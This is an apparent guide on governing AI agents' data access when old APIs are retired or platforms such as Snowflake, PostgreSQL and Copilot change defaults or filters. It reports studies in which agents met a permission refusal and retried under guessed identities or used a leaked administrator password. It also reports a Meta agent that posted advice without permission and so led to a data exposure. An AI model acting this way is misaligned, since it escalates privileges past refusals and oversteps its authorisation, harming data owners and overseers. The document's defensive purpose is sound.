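1. Find the remaining callers. Search the old interface's logs for every identity that has used it, over a period long enough to include rare jobs such as the year-end accounts. Sort the calls by operation, since the weak point may be one operation in an otherwise current API. Then search code, configuration files, documentation and agents' instructions for the old address, because an agent can start using it tomorrow without ever having called it before. Some APIs can list their outdated operations. In GraphQL, the query language Railway's API uses, this request does so:

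```graphql
{
  __schema {
    mutationType {
      fields(includeDeprecated: true) {
        name
        isDeprecated
        deprecationReason
      }
    }
  }
}
```

An operation without the "deprecated" mark may still lack a safeguard, so the list is only a start.

2. Compare the safeguards on both interfaces. Take each action that could do serious harm and write down what stands in its way on each route. For the two companies above, the comparison would have looked like this:

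| Action | Safeguard | Route that had it | Route that lacked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a Railway volume | 48 hours to undo | Dashboard | Public API |
| Delete a Railway volume | Email with a restoration link | Dashboard | Public API |
| Start a ServiceNow agent | Sign-in with a ServiceNow account | Newer API for outside agents | Virtual Agent API |

Where the old interface can take the missing safeguard, add it now instead of waiting for the closure.

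3. Move the callers and revoke the old tokens. Give each caller a new, narrower credential, check that it works, and then cancel the old one. If both interfaces accept the same token, cancelling it too early cuts the caller off from the new interface as well. Delete stray copies from files at the same time. Some of these tokens will have more power than anyone intended when they issued them, like the Google keys that began to open Gemini.

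4. Block the interface, starting with the operations that delete or change data. A trial block of an hour on a weekday morning, while people are at their desks, will reveal callers that the logs missed. The old address should keep answering during this stage, with a refusal that an agent can act on. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) tested five OpenAI models on failed calls, including ones with expired credentials or a missing permission. In those tests the correct response to a missing permission was to log in again and retry. On a closed interface that is the wrong response, so the message should state that the closure is permanent, name the replacement and say whom to ask. A team can also set the agent's side in advance. *AC4A* (2026), a proposed access-control system for agents, lets its operator choose whether an agent that meets a refusal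 should ask the user for permission, suggest a way to do without the resource, or keep retrying until somebody grants access. Asking suits a closed interface best. Since the system sets this through the agent's prompt, it guides the agent and does not bind it.

5. Watch for refused calls. Count them by identity, and contact the owner of each one. Check first how the interface reports a refusal. Railway's API answers a request it has denied with HTTP status 200, the code for success, and puts the denial in the body of the reply, so a monitor that counts only status codes would show no refusals. A run of attempts under different account names just after a refusal deserves a call to the agent's sponsor the same day.

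6. Delete the interface once a full business cycle has passed without a legitimate call. Remove its service accounts, roles, firewall openings, trusted-list entries and documentation with it. Then send a live probe, a test request made under the agent's own identity, to confirm that the old address no longer works, and update the baseline.

A customer that can't delete a vendor's old interface can still revoke its own tokens, block the old address at its firewall if the new interface uses a different address, and ask the vendor for a shutdown date.

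### Closing quickly or slowly

An abrupt closure breaks whatever still depends on the interface. On 27 August 2025, after a security incident, Salesforce cut off the Drift app, which belongs to the sales software company Salesloft. A day later it disabled every Salesloft integration "until further notice", according to Salesforce's *Security Advisories* (2025). Customers who relied on these connections had no time to prepare. But waiting for each customer to move would have left the route open to an attacker, which would have been worse than the disruption.

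A sudden closure carries an extra risk with agents, because an agent whose call fails may look for another way in, while a script stops or repeats the same call. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database, what decides* (2026) gave agents a task that their account lacked permission to complete. In 127 of 288 trials, the agent tried again under a guessed identity, such as "admin" or "root". The databases refused every attempt. In other tasks, the researchers left an administrator's password in a table the agents could read. The password appeared in an agent's results in 106 trials, and the agent used it in 24 of them. Two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, accounted for all 24, so stronger models may behave better. However, Claude Opus 4.6 was a leading model in April, and the PocketOS deletion also began with a credential that didn't work.

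These results are a reason to remove stray tokens before blocking anything, as in the order above. If an agent can't reach any other credential, looking for another way in will only produce more refused calls.

A long overlap also creates risks. Railway's dashboard had an undo period eight months before its API did, and in the last two weeks of those eight months at least two customers deleted production data through the API. An old interface can also gain new callers for as long as it works, because any agent that reads an old code sample may start using it. Railway now tells developers that a deprecated field keeps working through a "sunset window", but its documentation doesn't give the window's length. A team planning to retire an interface should set a date.

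How long the old interface should stay open depends mostly on what it lacks. Usually the best first step is to add the missing safeguard, because existing calls keep working and closing the interface becomes less urgent. Railway did this within about a week of the PocketOS deletion. If the team can't add the safeguard, and outsiders could get in without a credential of their own, it should close the interface at once, even though existing calls will break. In most other cases it makes sense to block deletions and changes within a few weeks and leave reading open for a quarter, unless the old interface also lacks a filter that the new one has. For an agent that reads customer records, a missing row-level policy on the old interface matters as much as a missing undo period, and reading should be blocked first.

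## Platform upgrades that change defaults or break filters

An upgrade can widen an agent's access even when nobody moves data, adds an interface or edits a permission. Some upgrades change a default, the value a system uses when nobody has chosen one, and others stop a filter from working. Snowflake, the data warehouse discussed earlier, is a useful example of changed defaults because it publishes its changes with dates and reference numbers.

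### When an unset value came to mean "all roles"

Each Snowflake session, meaning one continuous connection by a person or program, has one primary role and can have any number of secondary roles. Snowflake combines the privileges of all these roles, so a query succeeds if any active role allows it. Creating a table depends on the primary role alone, but the session can alter or delete tables that a secondary role owns.

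In Snowflake, each user's `DEFAULT_SECONDARY_ROLES` setting determines which secondary roles a session starts with. If the setting had no value, sessions used to start with none. Snowflake's *Default value of DEFAULT_SECONDARY_ROLES object property on users changed to (‘ALL’)* describes a change, BCR-1692, that replaced a missing value with `('ALL')`, meaning every role the user holds. The change applied to existing users as well as new ones, except where someone had explicitly set a value.

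Snowflake groups most such changes into bundles. According to its *Behavior change announcements*, a bundle is off at first so that administrators can test it, then on unless they opt out, and finally permanent. Snowflake delayed BCR-1692 by one bundle to give customers more time. According to *2024_08 Bundle (Generally Enabled)*, Snowflake turned the change on by default between 22 January and 13 February 2025, and customers lost the ability to opt out between 17 and 27 March.

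Consider the support agent whose service account holds three roles but works only under "support". Suppose its warehouse runs on Snowflake and nobody had set a value for its secondary roles when the change arrived. Let S, B and R be the sets of tables that the "support", "billing" and "reporting" roles can read. The agent's access grew from S to

S ∪ B ∪ R

which is 12 + 30 + 20 = 62 tables, because "support" could already read 5 of the 25 tables in "reporting". The query tool still connects under "support", and the account's list of roles is the same as before. Only a baseline that recorded the dormant roles and their tables would let a reviewer predict the 50 new ones.

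The limit on customer rows may go too, depending on how somebody wrote the policy. Suppose the company uses one row access policy for its customer and invoice tables, and the policy lets billing staff see every row:

```sql
CREATE ROW ACCESS POLICY support_rows AS (desk VARCHAR)
RETURNS BOOLEAN ->
    IS_ROLE_IN_SESSION('BILLING') OR desk = 'support';
```

`IS_ROLE_IN_SESSION` also checks secondary roles. Once "billing" is active, the condition is true for every row, so the agent can read all 200,000 customers instead of 8,000. Neither role could do this alone, because "support" can read only some of the table's rows, and "billing" is exempt from the row limit but has no access to the table. If the policy had used `CURRENT_ROLE() = 'BILLING'`, which checks only the primary role, the agent would still have been limited to 8,000 customers.

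The change is almost two years old, but the default still applies to any account created without a value. It makes little difference to an agent with a single role until somebody gives the account another role for a different job, perhaps months later. Snowflake's *USE SECONDARY ROLES* explains that under `ALL` the system recalculates the set of roles for every statement. An agent that is already connected can therefore use a new role in its next query.

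### Keeping an agent to one role

Setting `DEFAULT_SECONDARY_ROLES` to an empty list, `()`, prevents a Snowflake session from starting with secondary roles. NULL does not have this effect because Snowflake treats it as a missing value. The empty list only controls which roles are active at the start, so a program that can run its own commands may still switch the other roles on during the session.

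A session policy can forbid that. Snowflake's *Using session policies* describes the `ALLOWED_SECONDARY_ROLES` property, which an administrator can apply to the whole account, to all service users or to one user. For the support agent, the two settings together look like this:

```sql
ALTER USER support_agent SET DEFAULT_SECONDARY_ROLES = ();

CREATE SESSION POLICY governance.policies.one_role_only
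    ALLOWED_SECONDARY_ROLES = ();

ALTER USER support_agent
    SET SESSION POLICY governance.policies.one_role_only;
```

A session policy on a single user replaces the wider one instead of adding to it. If an administrator bans secondary roles for the whole company, but the agent has its own policy that sets only an idle timeout, the ban doesn't apply to the agent. To check, the team can connect as the agent, run `SELECT CURRENT_SECONDARY_ROLES()`, and then try to activate "billing". Snowflake should return an error that mentions the session policy.

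Snowflake also published a procedure that sets the empty list on every user with a blank value. It skips all other users, so an administrator cleaning up now should also find and change accounts that show `ALL`.

Setup instructions sometimes call for the wide setting. A guide on Microsoft's GitHub pages for connecting Copilot Studio agents to Snowflake tells readers to set `DEFAULT_SECONDARY_ROLES` to `('ALL')` so that the sign-in can find a usable role. A developer who follows it gives the agent every role held by the user it signs in as. If the connection needs secondary roles, a session policy that lists the permitted ones allows narrower access.

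Snowflake has since added a ceiling specifically for agents, which can block chosen roles while an agent is working. However, Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents* notes that Snowflake doesn't recognise an agent that connects through an ordinary API with a key pair or personal access token unless its account has the `SERVICE_AGENT` type. Many service accounts sign in this way, so the session policy above is the safer choice for them.

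An administrator who opted out of the original bundle, 2024_08, would also have postponed its stronger default password rules and its block on sharing query results along with a worksheet, a saved page of queries. Snowflake's *Deprecation of worksheet results sharing and secondary roles in dashboards* warned about customers who enabled the bundle and later disabled it. If someone had shared a worksheet in the meantime, believing that only the code was visible, the recipient would then see the results. Reversing an upgrade can therefore open access too, and a reviewer should compare access after a rollback as carefully as after the upgrade.

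### Snowflake's changes for agents in 2026

Snowflake made this year's main changes to its agents outside the bundles, so administrators had no general test period. Snowflake's *Unbundled behavior changes* lists them. Five bear directly on what agents can do:

| Change | Date | Way out |
|---|---|---|
| Every role can run agent tasks | Early August 2026 | Revoke `EXECUTE AGENT TASK` from PUBLIC |
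| Agent runs continue when the system refuses some tools | 2 September 2026 | Set `tool_not_accessible` to `legacy` or `reject` on each agent |
| The coding assistant requires one role fewer | Week of 19 October 2026 | Restrict the remaining roles, or set the daily credit limit to 0 |
| Agents can use a dashboard's data sources | From 26 October 2026, gradually | Set `dashboard_data_access` to FALSE on each agent and profile |
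| Every user gets a default way to send email | Planned for 18 January 2027 | Set `ENABLE_DEFAULT_EMAIL_NOTIFICATION` to FALSE |

The list is a poor guide to what is already in force. It still files the agent-task change under upcoming changes, with a date in late July. Snowflake's detailed notice gives 3–5 August, and its feature guide now describes the feature as on by default for all users. The list also still marks the coding assistant change as pending, though its planned week has passed, and the assistant's guide describes the rules both before and after the change. An administrator has to check the account itself, for instance by listing the grants to PUBLIC and reading the properties of each agent.

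Only the dashboard change lets agents read data they could not use before. When someone asks an agent about a dashboard, the agent can now query the sources behind it, including sources the agent's builder never connected. For example, a sales agent approved for three tables might draw on a finance dashboard's cost data. Snowflake calls the FALSE setting "the narrower behavior". Its entry doesn't explain whose rights apply to the dashboard's sources, so a team should test this with an account that can open the dashboard but not one of the tables behind it.

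After the email change, an agent that can run SQL and read salary figures could email them to a colleague whose own roles don't give access to them. The harm is limited because Snowflake sends email only to users in the same account, according to its *Sending email notifications*. Snowflake may keep the content of a message for up to 30 days.

Administrators could easily miss the email grant, because Snowflake will give it to an application role called `SNOWFLAKE.PUBLIC` rather than the ordinary PUBLIC role. Setting the parameter to FALSE stops users from sending email but leaves the grant in place, so anyone who later sets it back to TRUE lets everyone send email again. An earlier version of the list gave 30 November as the start date, and the January date may move again.

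Some upgrades add a function, such as letting Snowflake users with the right to run agent tasks schedule an agent to repeat a question, as often as once an hour, and email them the answer. According to Snowflake, each run uses the user's own role, and row access and masking policies still apply. The agent can therefore read only what its user can, but it now runs unattended.

On 21 August, Snowflake's *CoCo automations in CLI and Snowsight (Preview)* (2026) announced that the same privilege also let CoCo, Snowflake's coding assistant, run unattended on a schedule. An administrator who had accepted the grant in early August for weekly sales reports was now also allowing unattended runs of an assistant that can write and execute SQL.

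Snowflake has dropped the requirement that users hold the `COPILOT_USER` role to use CoCo in its web interface. Its *CoCo in Snowsight* page explains that users previously needed this role as well as one of two Cortex roles. Every user has one of those Cortex roles, `CORTEX_USER`, by default. A company that kept contractors from using the assistant by withholding `COPILOT_USER` loses that control when the change reaches its account, and Snowflake offers no opt-out period.

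CoCo works within its user's roles, so it gives contractors a new tool but no new data access. But it can switch to another of the user's roles on request, which makes any forgotten role easier to use. Revoking `CORTEX_USER` from everyone would also switch off Snowflake's other AI features for people who need them, unless the administrator grants it back role by role. If a company doesn't want the assistant at all, setting a daily credit limit of 0 is simpler. A limit set on an individual user overrides the account's limit, so the administrator also needs to check for those.

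The change to refused tools grants no new privileges either. Before September, a request to an agent failed if the caller's role lacked access to any one of its search, analysis, MCP or skill tools. According to Snowflake, the agent now answers with the tools that remain and attaches a warning. This matters in two situations:

- A team may have relied on the old failure to keep people out. If it withheld one tool from temporary staff and so blocked the whole agent, temporary staff can now use the rest of it.
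- A monitor that counts error codes will miss these refusals, because the request now returns the code for success, as Railway's API does. The monitor has to look for warning code 399569 in the reply or in the agent's trace.

There is no account-wide switch for this, so a team has to edit each agent. Because committed versions cannot change, the team must commit a new version with the setting and point its callers to it.

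Between 29 August and 2 September, Snowflake began to let service users, which are accounts for programs, sign in through SAML, the standard behind many companies' single sign-on pages. This gives those accounts another way in unless an authentication policy forbids it. Since May, Snowflake has also no longer treated new columns in its system views as behaviour changes. If a tool hides named columns of such a view from an agent, the agent will see any new column, so the tool should instead list the columns the agent may see.

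Many of these changes arrive through PUBLIC, the role that everyone holds automatically. According to Snowflake's list, it gave PUBLIC six new privileges or roles between March 2025 and August 2026, two of them on the same day. Each reached every agent in every account without changing the agent's own grants, so a baseline that leaves out PUBLIC would not show any of them.

### A safer default that upgraded databases did not get

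A vendor can also tighten a default and leave existing customers with the loose one. PostgreSQL did this in version 15, released in October 2022. PostgreSQL databases normally have a schema called "public", and before that release any user who could connect could, by default, create tables and functions in it.

PostgreSQL 15 removed the default permission that let all users create objects in a database's public schema. According to the release notes, the change applies to new installations and newly created databases, while upgrading an installation or restoring a database from a dump preserves the existing permissions. The notes recommend that owners of existing databases with several users consider revoking the permission themselves.

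An administrator who knows that PostgreSQL 15 stopped letting all users create tables in the public schema by default may therefore wrongly assume that the company's own database has this restriction. Testing the agent on a new version 15 database can reinforce the mistake, because the agent cannot create a table there. The agent still can in the production database, which the team has upgraded through every version since 2017.

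Under the old permission, an agent approved only to read could copy the rows it can see into a new table. That table would have no row-level policy, and the agent, as its owner, could open it to everybody. The agent could also create a function with the same name as one that other people's queries use. PostgreSQL might then run the agent's version with the rights of whoever made the query, possibly an administrator. The project published a security notice about the second risk, CVE-2018-1058, four years before it changed the default.

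The check takes one line, and so does the correction. Both apply only to the database in which somebody runs them, so the team has to repeat them in each one:

```sql
-- Can the agent's role create objects in "public"?
SELECT has_schema_privilege('support', 'public', 'CREATE');

-- Remove the old default
REVOKE CREATE ON SCHEMA public FROM PUBLIC;
```

Some older programs create their own tables in "public" and will fail after the second command. The team should find these programs before running it and grant the permission only to their roles.

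Microsoft announced in *What's coming?*, a notice for Azure Databricks customers, that new projects on one version of Lakebase, a PostgreSQL service, would have password login off by default from May 2026. Existing projects kept their settings, so a password left in an agent's configuration file could still open one, even though the current documentation describes password login as off by default.

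Vendors have a fair reason to keep the old settings on upgraded databases, since tightening them all at once would break programs that depend on the old behaviour. As a result, a product's documented default describes only what a new customer gets, so the baseline for an upgraded system should record the value in force.

### A filter that failed with every setting correct

Someone who read the settings carefully could have found the problem in the Snowflake and PostgreSQL examples, but not the fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant that answers questions from a user's mail and files. A company can put a sensitivity label such as "Confidential" on an email and write a data loss prevention (DLP) policy to stop Copilot from using anything with that label. In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised labelled emails despite such policies, in real use and with no attacker involved.

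Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that the fault, which Microsoft tracked as CW1226324, affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders and apparently no others. Sent replies often quote the messages they answer, so the fault probably exposed other people's words to Copilot too, as TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) points out.

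Customers first reported the fault on 21 January 2026. Microsoft issued a service alert on 3 February, and a log seen by The Stack shows that it had identified a code fault and begun to deploy a patch within three hours of logging the problem. The patch was still rolling out on 10 February. On 19 February Microsoft was still monitoring the rollout to the remaining customers, and expected to finish by its next update, due on 24 February. For at least part of this period, some companies were relying on a policy that didn't work.

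They had little warning. The alert described Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages" but left out that it was bypassing a security policy, and the press didn't report on it for two weeks.

Microsoft says nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. In a statement to The Stack, it said the user had written the exposed emails, which were stored in that user's own Drafts and Sent Items, and that its access controls and data protection policies "remained intact". It conceded that Copilot should have excluded the protected content.

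The statement is about what people may access, but the policy restricted Copilot. A lawyer may read her own draft settlement, but the firm labelled it so that Copilot would not process it for anyone. Copilot therefore went beyond the access the firm had approved, even though the lawyer did not. Office 365 IT Pros concedes that exposing a user's own drafts may be less serious, since nobody else has received them, but holds that "a policy is a policy" and Copilot should not break it. The Stack asked Microsoft whether sensitive information had crossed boundaries inside customers' organisations, and got no answer.

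Nobody outside Microsoft knows whether an update introduced the fault. The Stack could not establish whether an update broke the policy on 21 January or users only first complained that day, and Office 365 IT Pros wondered whether the faulty code had always been there. Harry Mylonas, a cloud governance specialist quoted by The Stack, argued that a customer's security is only as strong as the provider's latest code release. He may be right, but the known facts don't show that a release caused this failure. If the fault was older, a company that tested its policy only after announced updates might never have caught it.

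Either way, the companies had labelled the emails, covered them with the policy and set the rule to exclude them from Copilot. An auditor who compared these settings with the baseline would have found no difference, because the fault was in the code that applied the rule. In the formula for effective access, F should have contained the labelled emails in every folder, but it contained only some of them.

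Only a test could have revealed the fault. Office 365 IT Pros ran one after the fix arrived, sending an email labelled Confidential about an invented "Project Bunny" and asking Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content. The same test in late January should have exposed the fault if the tester had asked about a message in Sent Items or Drafts rather than the inbox.

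A company can build on this by putting a labelled message with its own invented phrase in each kind of folder, along with one unlabelled message. The unlabelled message shows whether Copilot's search is working, since a broken search could also leave out the labelled ones. If Copilot describes the unlabelled message and withholds every labelled one, the filter is working in those folders that day. Customers can't see when Microsoft changes the code behind the service, so it makes sense to run the test on a schedule, perhaps weekly, as well as after any announced change.

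## Deciding which changes call for a new access review

Testing only after announced upgrades can miss faults like the one in Copilot Chat, but reviewing every agent after every change will soon give reviewers more work than they can do properly. The person responsible needs criteria for which changes call for a review, and scheduled reviews to cover unannounced changes.

### How long extra access waits for a scheduled review

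Suppose a company reviews its agents' access every T days, and an agent gains access at a random moment between two reviews. The wait until the next review can be anything from zero to T days, with every length equally likely, so the average is

T ÷ 2

If the company reviews access every 90 days, the agent keeps the extra access for 45 days on average and 90 at worst. Reviewing every six months doubles both figures. With 90-day reviews, eight such changes a year add up to 8 × 45 = 360 days of unapproved access, so on average the company has about one open case at a time.

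The timing of real changes isn't random. A company that holds back its upgrades until the auditors have finished will make most of them just after a review, when the wait for the next one is longest. If reviews are quarterly, an upgrade made five days after one goes unexamined for 85 days.

A scheduled review can also miss access that opens and closes between two reviews. If reviews are T days apart and the access lasts L days, where L is less than T, the chance that a review falls while the access is open is L ÷ T. If an agent can read a staging copy for ten days and reviews are 90 days apart, that chance is one in nine.

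A script can compare an agent's settings with the baseline every night, which cuts the average time to detect a change that appears in the settings to half a day. People could not review every agent's access that often, so it makes sense to schedule comparisons and reviews separately.

### What the rules ask for

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) is a catalogue of safeguards for US federal agencies and anyone else who wants to use it. Its rules on changes are separate from its rules on access. Organisations must analyse the security impact of a change before making it (control CM-4), and an enhancement, CM-4(2), adds a check afterwards that the affected safeguards still work. Another control requires organisations to update their record of a system's configuration whenever they install or upgrade a component.

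Under NIST's access rules, an organisation reviews its accounts (AC-2) and the need for privileges (AC-6(7)) at intervals it sets itself. NIST acknowledges that the need for a privilege may change along with technologies and working environments, but its remedy is a periodic review, so no account rule requires anyone to check an agent's account after an upgrade. A careful team can still find grounds for that check in CM-4(2), because a row-level policy is a safeguard that an upgrade may affect.

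The catalogue does not mention AI agents, but it applies least privilege to "processes acting on behalf of users" and counts service accounts among the accounts to manage. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes a project to adapt the catalogue to AI. As of the page's last update in October 2026, the versions for single agents and for groups of agents were still proposals.

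PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard for companies that handle card data, requires a review of user accounts at least every six months, according to myctrl.tools, which reproduces the text. A separate rule, quoted in Cloudaware's *7.2.5.1 All access by application and system accounts and related access privileges*, requires the company to review application and system accounts at a frequency based on its own risk analysis. An agent with its own service account would presumably fall under that rule, while an agent that uses an employee's access rights depends on the six-monthly review of that employee's account.

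The stated purpose of the rule for application accounts, as WithPCI reproduces it, is to find excessive rights that remain after a system's functions change, but the rule requires reviews at an interval, not after each change. Requirement 6.5.2 of the standard separately requires the company to confirm, after a significant change, that all applicable requirements are in place on the new or changed systems. Those requirements include the access rules, so 6.5.2 is a stronger reason to check an agent after a migration than either review rule.

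The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applies to banks, insurers and other financial firms (*Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2022). Article 8 requires all but the smallest firms to assess the risks of each major change to their network and information systems, or to the processes that affect them (Springlex, *Article 8 Identification*). Firms must also update their inventories at each major change (*Article 8, Identification, Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)*).

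DORA is strictest about legacy systems. Firms must assess them at least once a year, and before and after connecting any technology, application or system. Asked whether "connecting" covers every change, the European insurance regulator, EIOPA, answered in *DORA033* that it covers integrations, links between tools, and changes to legacy systems that can add dependencies or vulnerabilities. On that reading, giving an agent a tool that queries a legacy ledger calls for one assessment before the connection and another after it.

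DORA's definition of a legacy system is narrow. Springlex's *Article 3 Definitions* describes a system that has reached the end of its life and is unsuitable for upgrades or fixes. An old API that its vendor still maintains, like the one used to delete PocketOS's data, would not qualify.

FedRAMP, the US programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, issued new rules on 24 June 2026. Its *Significant Change Notification* (2026) requires cloud providers to tell their agency customers about some kinds of change. Existing providers must comply from 1 January 2027, though some have a grace period. The rules don't require agencies to act on a notice, so each agency decides whether to review its AI agents' access.

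Of these documents, only the joint guidance from six national agencies, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, was written about agents. It describes a hypothetical company that checks a procurement agent's permissions only at deployment. An attacker later takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's excessive privileges to approve payments. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend logging changes to an agent's identity and privileges, and auditing regularly for drift. They set no interval for the audits and do not ask for a review after a platform change.

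One recommendation is to check an agent's authorisation afresh at every request. This stops the agent from relying on a withdrawn permission. It doesn't help when a role has become broader, because the check uses the role's current permissions and lets the request through.

In June, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) came closer to linking agents with system changes by publishing an addendum on agents to its technical standard. The addendum recommends monitoring agents' authorisations and changes in their operating environment, according to Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI*.

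| Rules | After a change | By the calendar | Name AI agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53 | Impact analysis before, check of affected safeguards after | Accounts and privileges, at an interval the organisation sets | No |
| PCI DSS | Confirmation that all applicable requirements are in place | User accounts every six months; application accounts at an interval the company sets | No |
| DORA | Risk assessment at each major change, and before and after connecting anything to a legacy system | Legacy systems at least yearly | No |
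| FedRAMP | Notice from provider to customer | Quarterly reports from the provider | No, but some examples involve AI features |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Nothing on platform changes | "Regular" audits, with no interval | Yes |

None of them requires a company to review an agent's access when the platform underneath it changes. A company can meet the requirements for scheduled reviews and still leave an agent for months with the wider access that a change opened, so it has to write its own rule for which changes call for a review.

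### A decision table

The table below uses three responses. A full review covers all of an agent's access and includes live probes. In a comparison, a script or an administrator checks the agent's access against the baseline, and the sponsor decides whether the agent keeps any new access. If there is none, nobody has to sign off. "Nothing" means waiting for the next scheduled comparison.

| How access widens | Own team, through the change process | Vendor | Agent or person outside the process |
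|---|---|---|---|
| A grant gains power | Comparison | Comparison, for every agent that holds the role | Full review |
| New data falls under an old grant | Nothing for everyday files; comparison for a bulk load or a new folder | Comparison | Comparison |
| A restriction is lost | Full review | Full review | Full review |
| A second route opens | Full review | Full review if the agent's credential works on the new route; otherwise nothing | Full review |

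A lost restriction always gets a full review because the settings may look right even though the filter has stopped working, as happened with Copilot Chat. A new route also gets a full review because the filters on the old route may not cover it. But when an existing grant starts to allow more, comparing it with a baseline of actual permissions will reveal any added access, so people only need to review the grant if the comparison finds some. After Snowflake's change to secondary roles, for example, the sponsor would have had to explain why a support agent needed 50 more tables.

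The table's weakest entry is the one for everyday files. It would let through, without a review, the payroll file that the dental practice's manager saved in the shared folder. No company can hold a review every time somebody saves a document, so it is better to keep agents out of general-purpose folders. Where that isn't possible, a nightly search for new files with words like "salary" in their names, or with a confidential label, will catch some mistakes.

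An unapproved change to a role or a route gets a full review because nobody has worked out its effects in advance. A misplaced file is easier to judge, since the comparison shows which agents could open it. The file should first go back where it belongs.

A migration usually involves all four kinds of widening, so it needs a full review when the agent switches to the new system. A comparison after the cleanup then shows whether the staging copies and loader accounts are gone. No review or comparison is needed for changes that don't affect roles, data, filters or routes, such as adding server capacity, tuning performance, or replacing an expiring key with one that has the same rights.

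The easiest place to sort each change into the table is the change request form, which needs only one added question, asking whether the change affects a role, data source, filter or address listed in any agent's baseline. The NIST catalogue already calls for an impact analysis at this point, and recommends including security and privacy staff among the people who approve changes, because a change can have unintended side effects. Automatically notifying the agent's sponsor when the work is finished takes little extra work.

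### Hearing about vendors' changes

The customer's form doesn't capture changes made by vendors, so the customer has to find out about them another way. For each system in the baseline, someone should write down where the vendor announces changes and who reads the announcements. One source may not be enough, since Snowflake published this year's main changes for agents on a list separate from its usual bundles.

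If the vendor offers an opt-out window, the team should put its opening and closing dates on the calendar. The best time for the comparison is while the change is on in a test account and still off in the real one. After the window closes, the team can no longer opt out and can only limit any harm from the change.

Most large platforms can also send an alert when somebody edits a role or an access policy. These alerts are good at catching edits made by the customer's own staff or by an agent that can change permissions. They may miss a vendor's change to what an existing role covers, because the customer's own settings stay the same.

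The new FedRAMP rules are a useful model for what to request from a vendor. Each change notice must include the reason for the change, its effect on customers, any settings that customers must now manage, and a copy of the impact analysis. Providers must keep a year of notices available and publish them in a machine-readable format, so a script could compare them with an agent's baseline. The amount of warning customers get depends on how the provider classifies the change.

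| Type of change | Examples | Notice to customers |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary patches, firewall rule updates, new access tokens | None |
| Adaptive | Swapping one managed database for a similar one, adding a model to an approved AI service | Within 10 business days after the change |
| Transformative | Moving large amounts of customer data between data centres, adding an AI feature that uses customer data in a new way | 30 and 10 business days before, then within 5 business days after finishing and again after checking |

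Providers must also list their transformative changes in a quarterly report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

The middle category is the difficult one for agents. When a provider swaps a managed database, row-level policies can get lost, and a customer may hear of the swap two weeks later. In an emergency, a provider may make even a transformative change first and send the notices afterwards. A private company may get less notice than this, because the rules cover notices to government customers.

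Even a customer who reads everything will miss some changes:

- The vendor may give no notice. Owners of published Google keys received none when those keys began to open Gemini.
- The vendor may not know of the change, as when a fault stops a filter working.
- The vendor may stop announcing changes of a certain kind, as Snowflake did in May with new columns in its system views. A customer who relied on those notices would see only that they had stopped, which is easy to mistake for a quiet period.
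- The notice may go to a platform administrator who has never heard of the agent.

The cost of these gaps is easy to estimate. Let p be the share of widenings that the team hears about, d the days it takes to deal with one of those, and T the length of the scheduled cycle that catches the rest. The average wait is then

p × d + (1 − p) × T ÷ 2

If the team hears about 80% of widenings and deals with each in two days, and the rest wait an average of 45 days for a 90-day review, the average delay is 1.6 + 9 = 10.6 days. Most of that comes from the 20% the team never heard about. Dealing with the known ones in one day instead of two would save less than a day. Comparing settings every week would catch the others in 3.5 days on average and cut the overall average to 2.3 days, provided the settings show the change. For a broken filter, the team needs to run a scheduled test, such as the planted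 emails described for Copilot.

### The Meta incident

In March 2026, an engineer at Meta followed an AI agent's advice and exposed sensitive data to colleagues who were not authorised to see it. The Information, a technology news site, first reported the incident, which happened in real use and involved no outside attacker. According to The Tech Portal, the engineer had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague asked an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent posted a reply without permission, and its advice was wrong. Once the engineer followed it, other engineers could see large amounts of company and user data.

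The access lasted about two hours, or "over two hours" according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", the second-highest level on its internal scale. *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026) gives a slightly different account of the start, describing a routine query to an internal agent, but agrees on the rest.

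Meta told The Guardian that "no user data was mishandled". It has not disclosed how much data was visible, what kind it was, or how many people could see it, so outsiders cannot check how serious the exposure was. The Tech Portal reports that Meta revoked the unintended permissions and reviewed how it deploys agents.

The people who gained access here were employees, and the published accounts do not mention any agent reading the data. Nik Kairinos, the head of an AI safety company, told ITPro that the agent needed no privileged access, only a person who trusted its output. An inventory of what the agent could reach would have raised no concern, even though its advice led to an access change that it may not have been able to make itself.

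None of the accounts describes anyone reviewing the change before it took effect. A scheduled review would almost certainly have missed it, since the chance of catching a two-hour window in a 90-day cycle is about one in 1,080. An alert on permission edits would have been much more likely to catch it. For the most sensitive systems, the NIST catalogue has a stronger control that requires two qualified people to approve and carry out a change. The second approval adds little if the second person relies on the same agent's explanation, so that person should check who would gain access.

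This case falls in the right-hand column of the decision table, and closing the access is only part of the response. Any agent working with those engineers' rights could also have read the data, and might have saved some of it in its memory or in a search index. A full review should therefore look for copies that agents made while the access was open. The table treats permission changes made by an agent the same way, though the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise against letting agents modify their own privileges at all.

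### Reviews that nobody reads

The main objection to reviewing access after every change is that reviewers will stop paying attention. A manager who receives the same list of 60 permissions for the twentieth time will approve it without reading it. Such an approval may be worse than none, because it leaves a signature on file for access that nobody examined. Formal standards may encourage these approvals. PCI DSS requires management to acknowledge that access remains appropriate, and a signature is the easiest proof of acknowledgment to collect.

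Careless reviews also lengthen the wait. If reviewers notice any given problem with probability c, some problems survive several reviews, and the average wait becomes

T ÷ 2 + T × (1 − c) ÷ c

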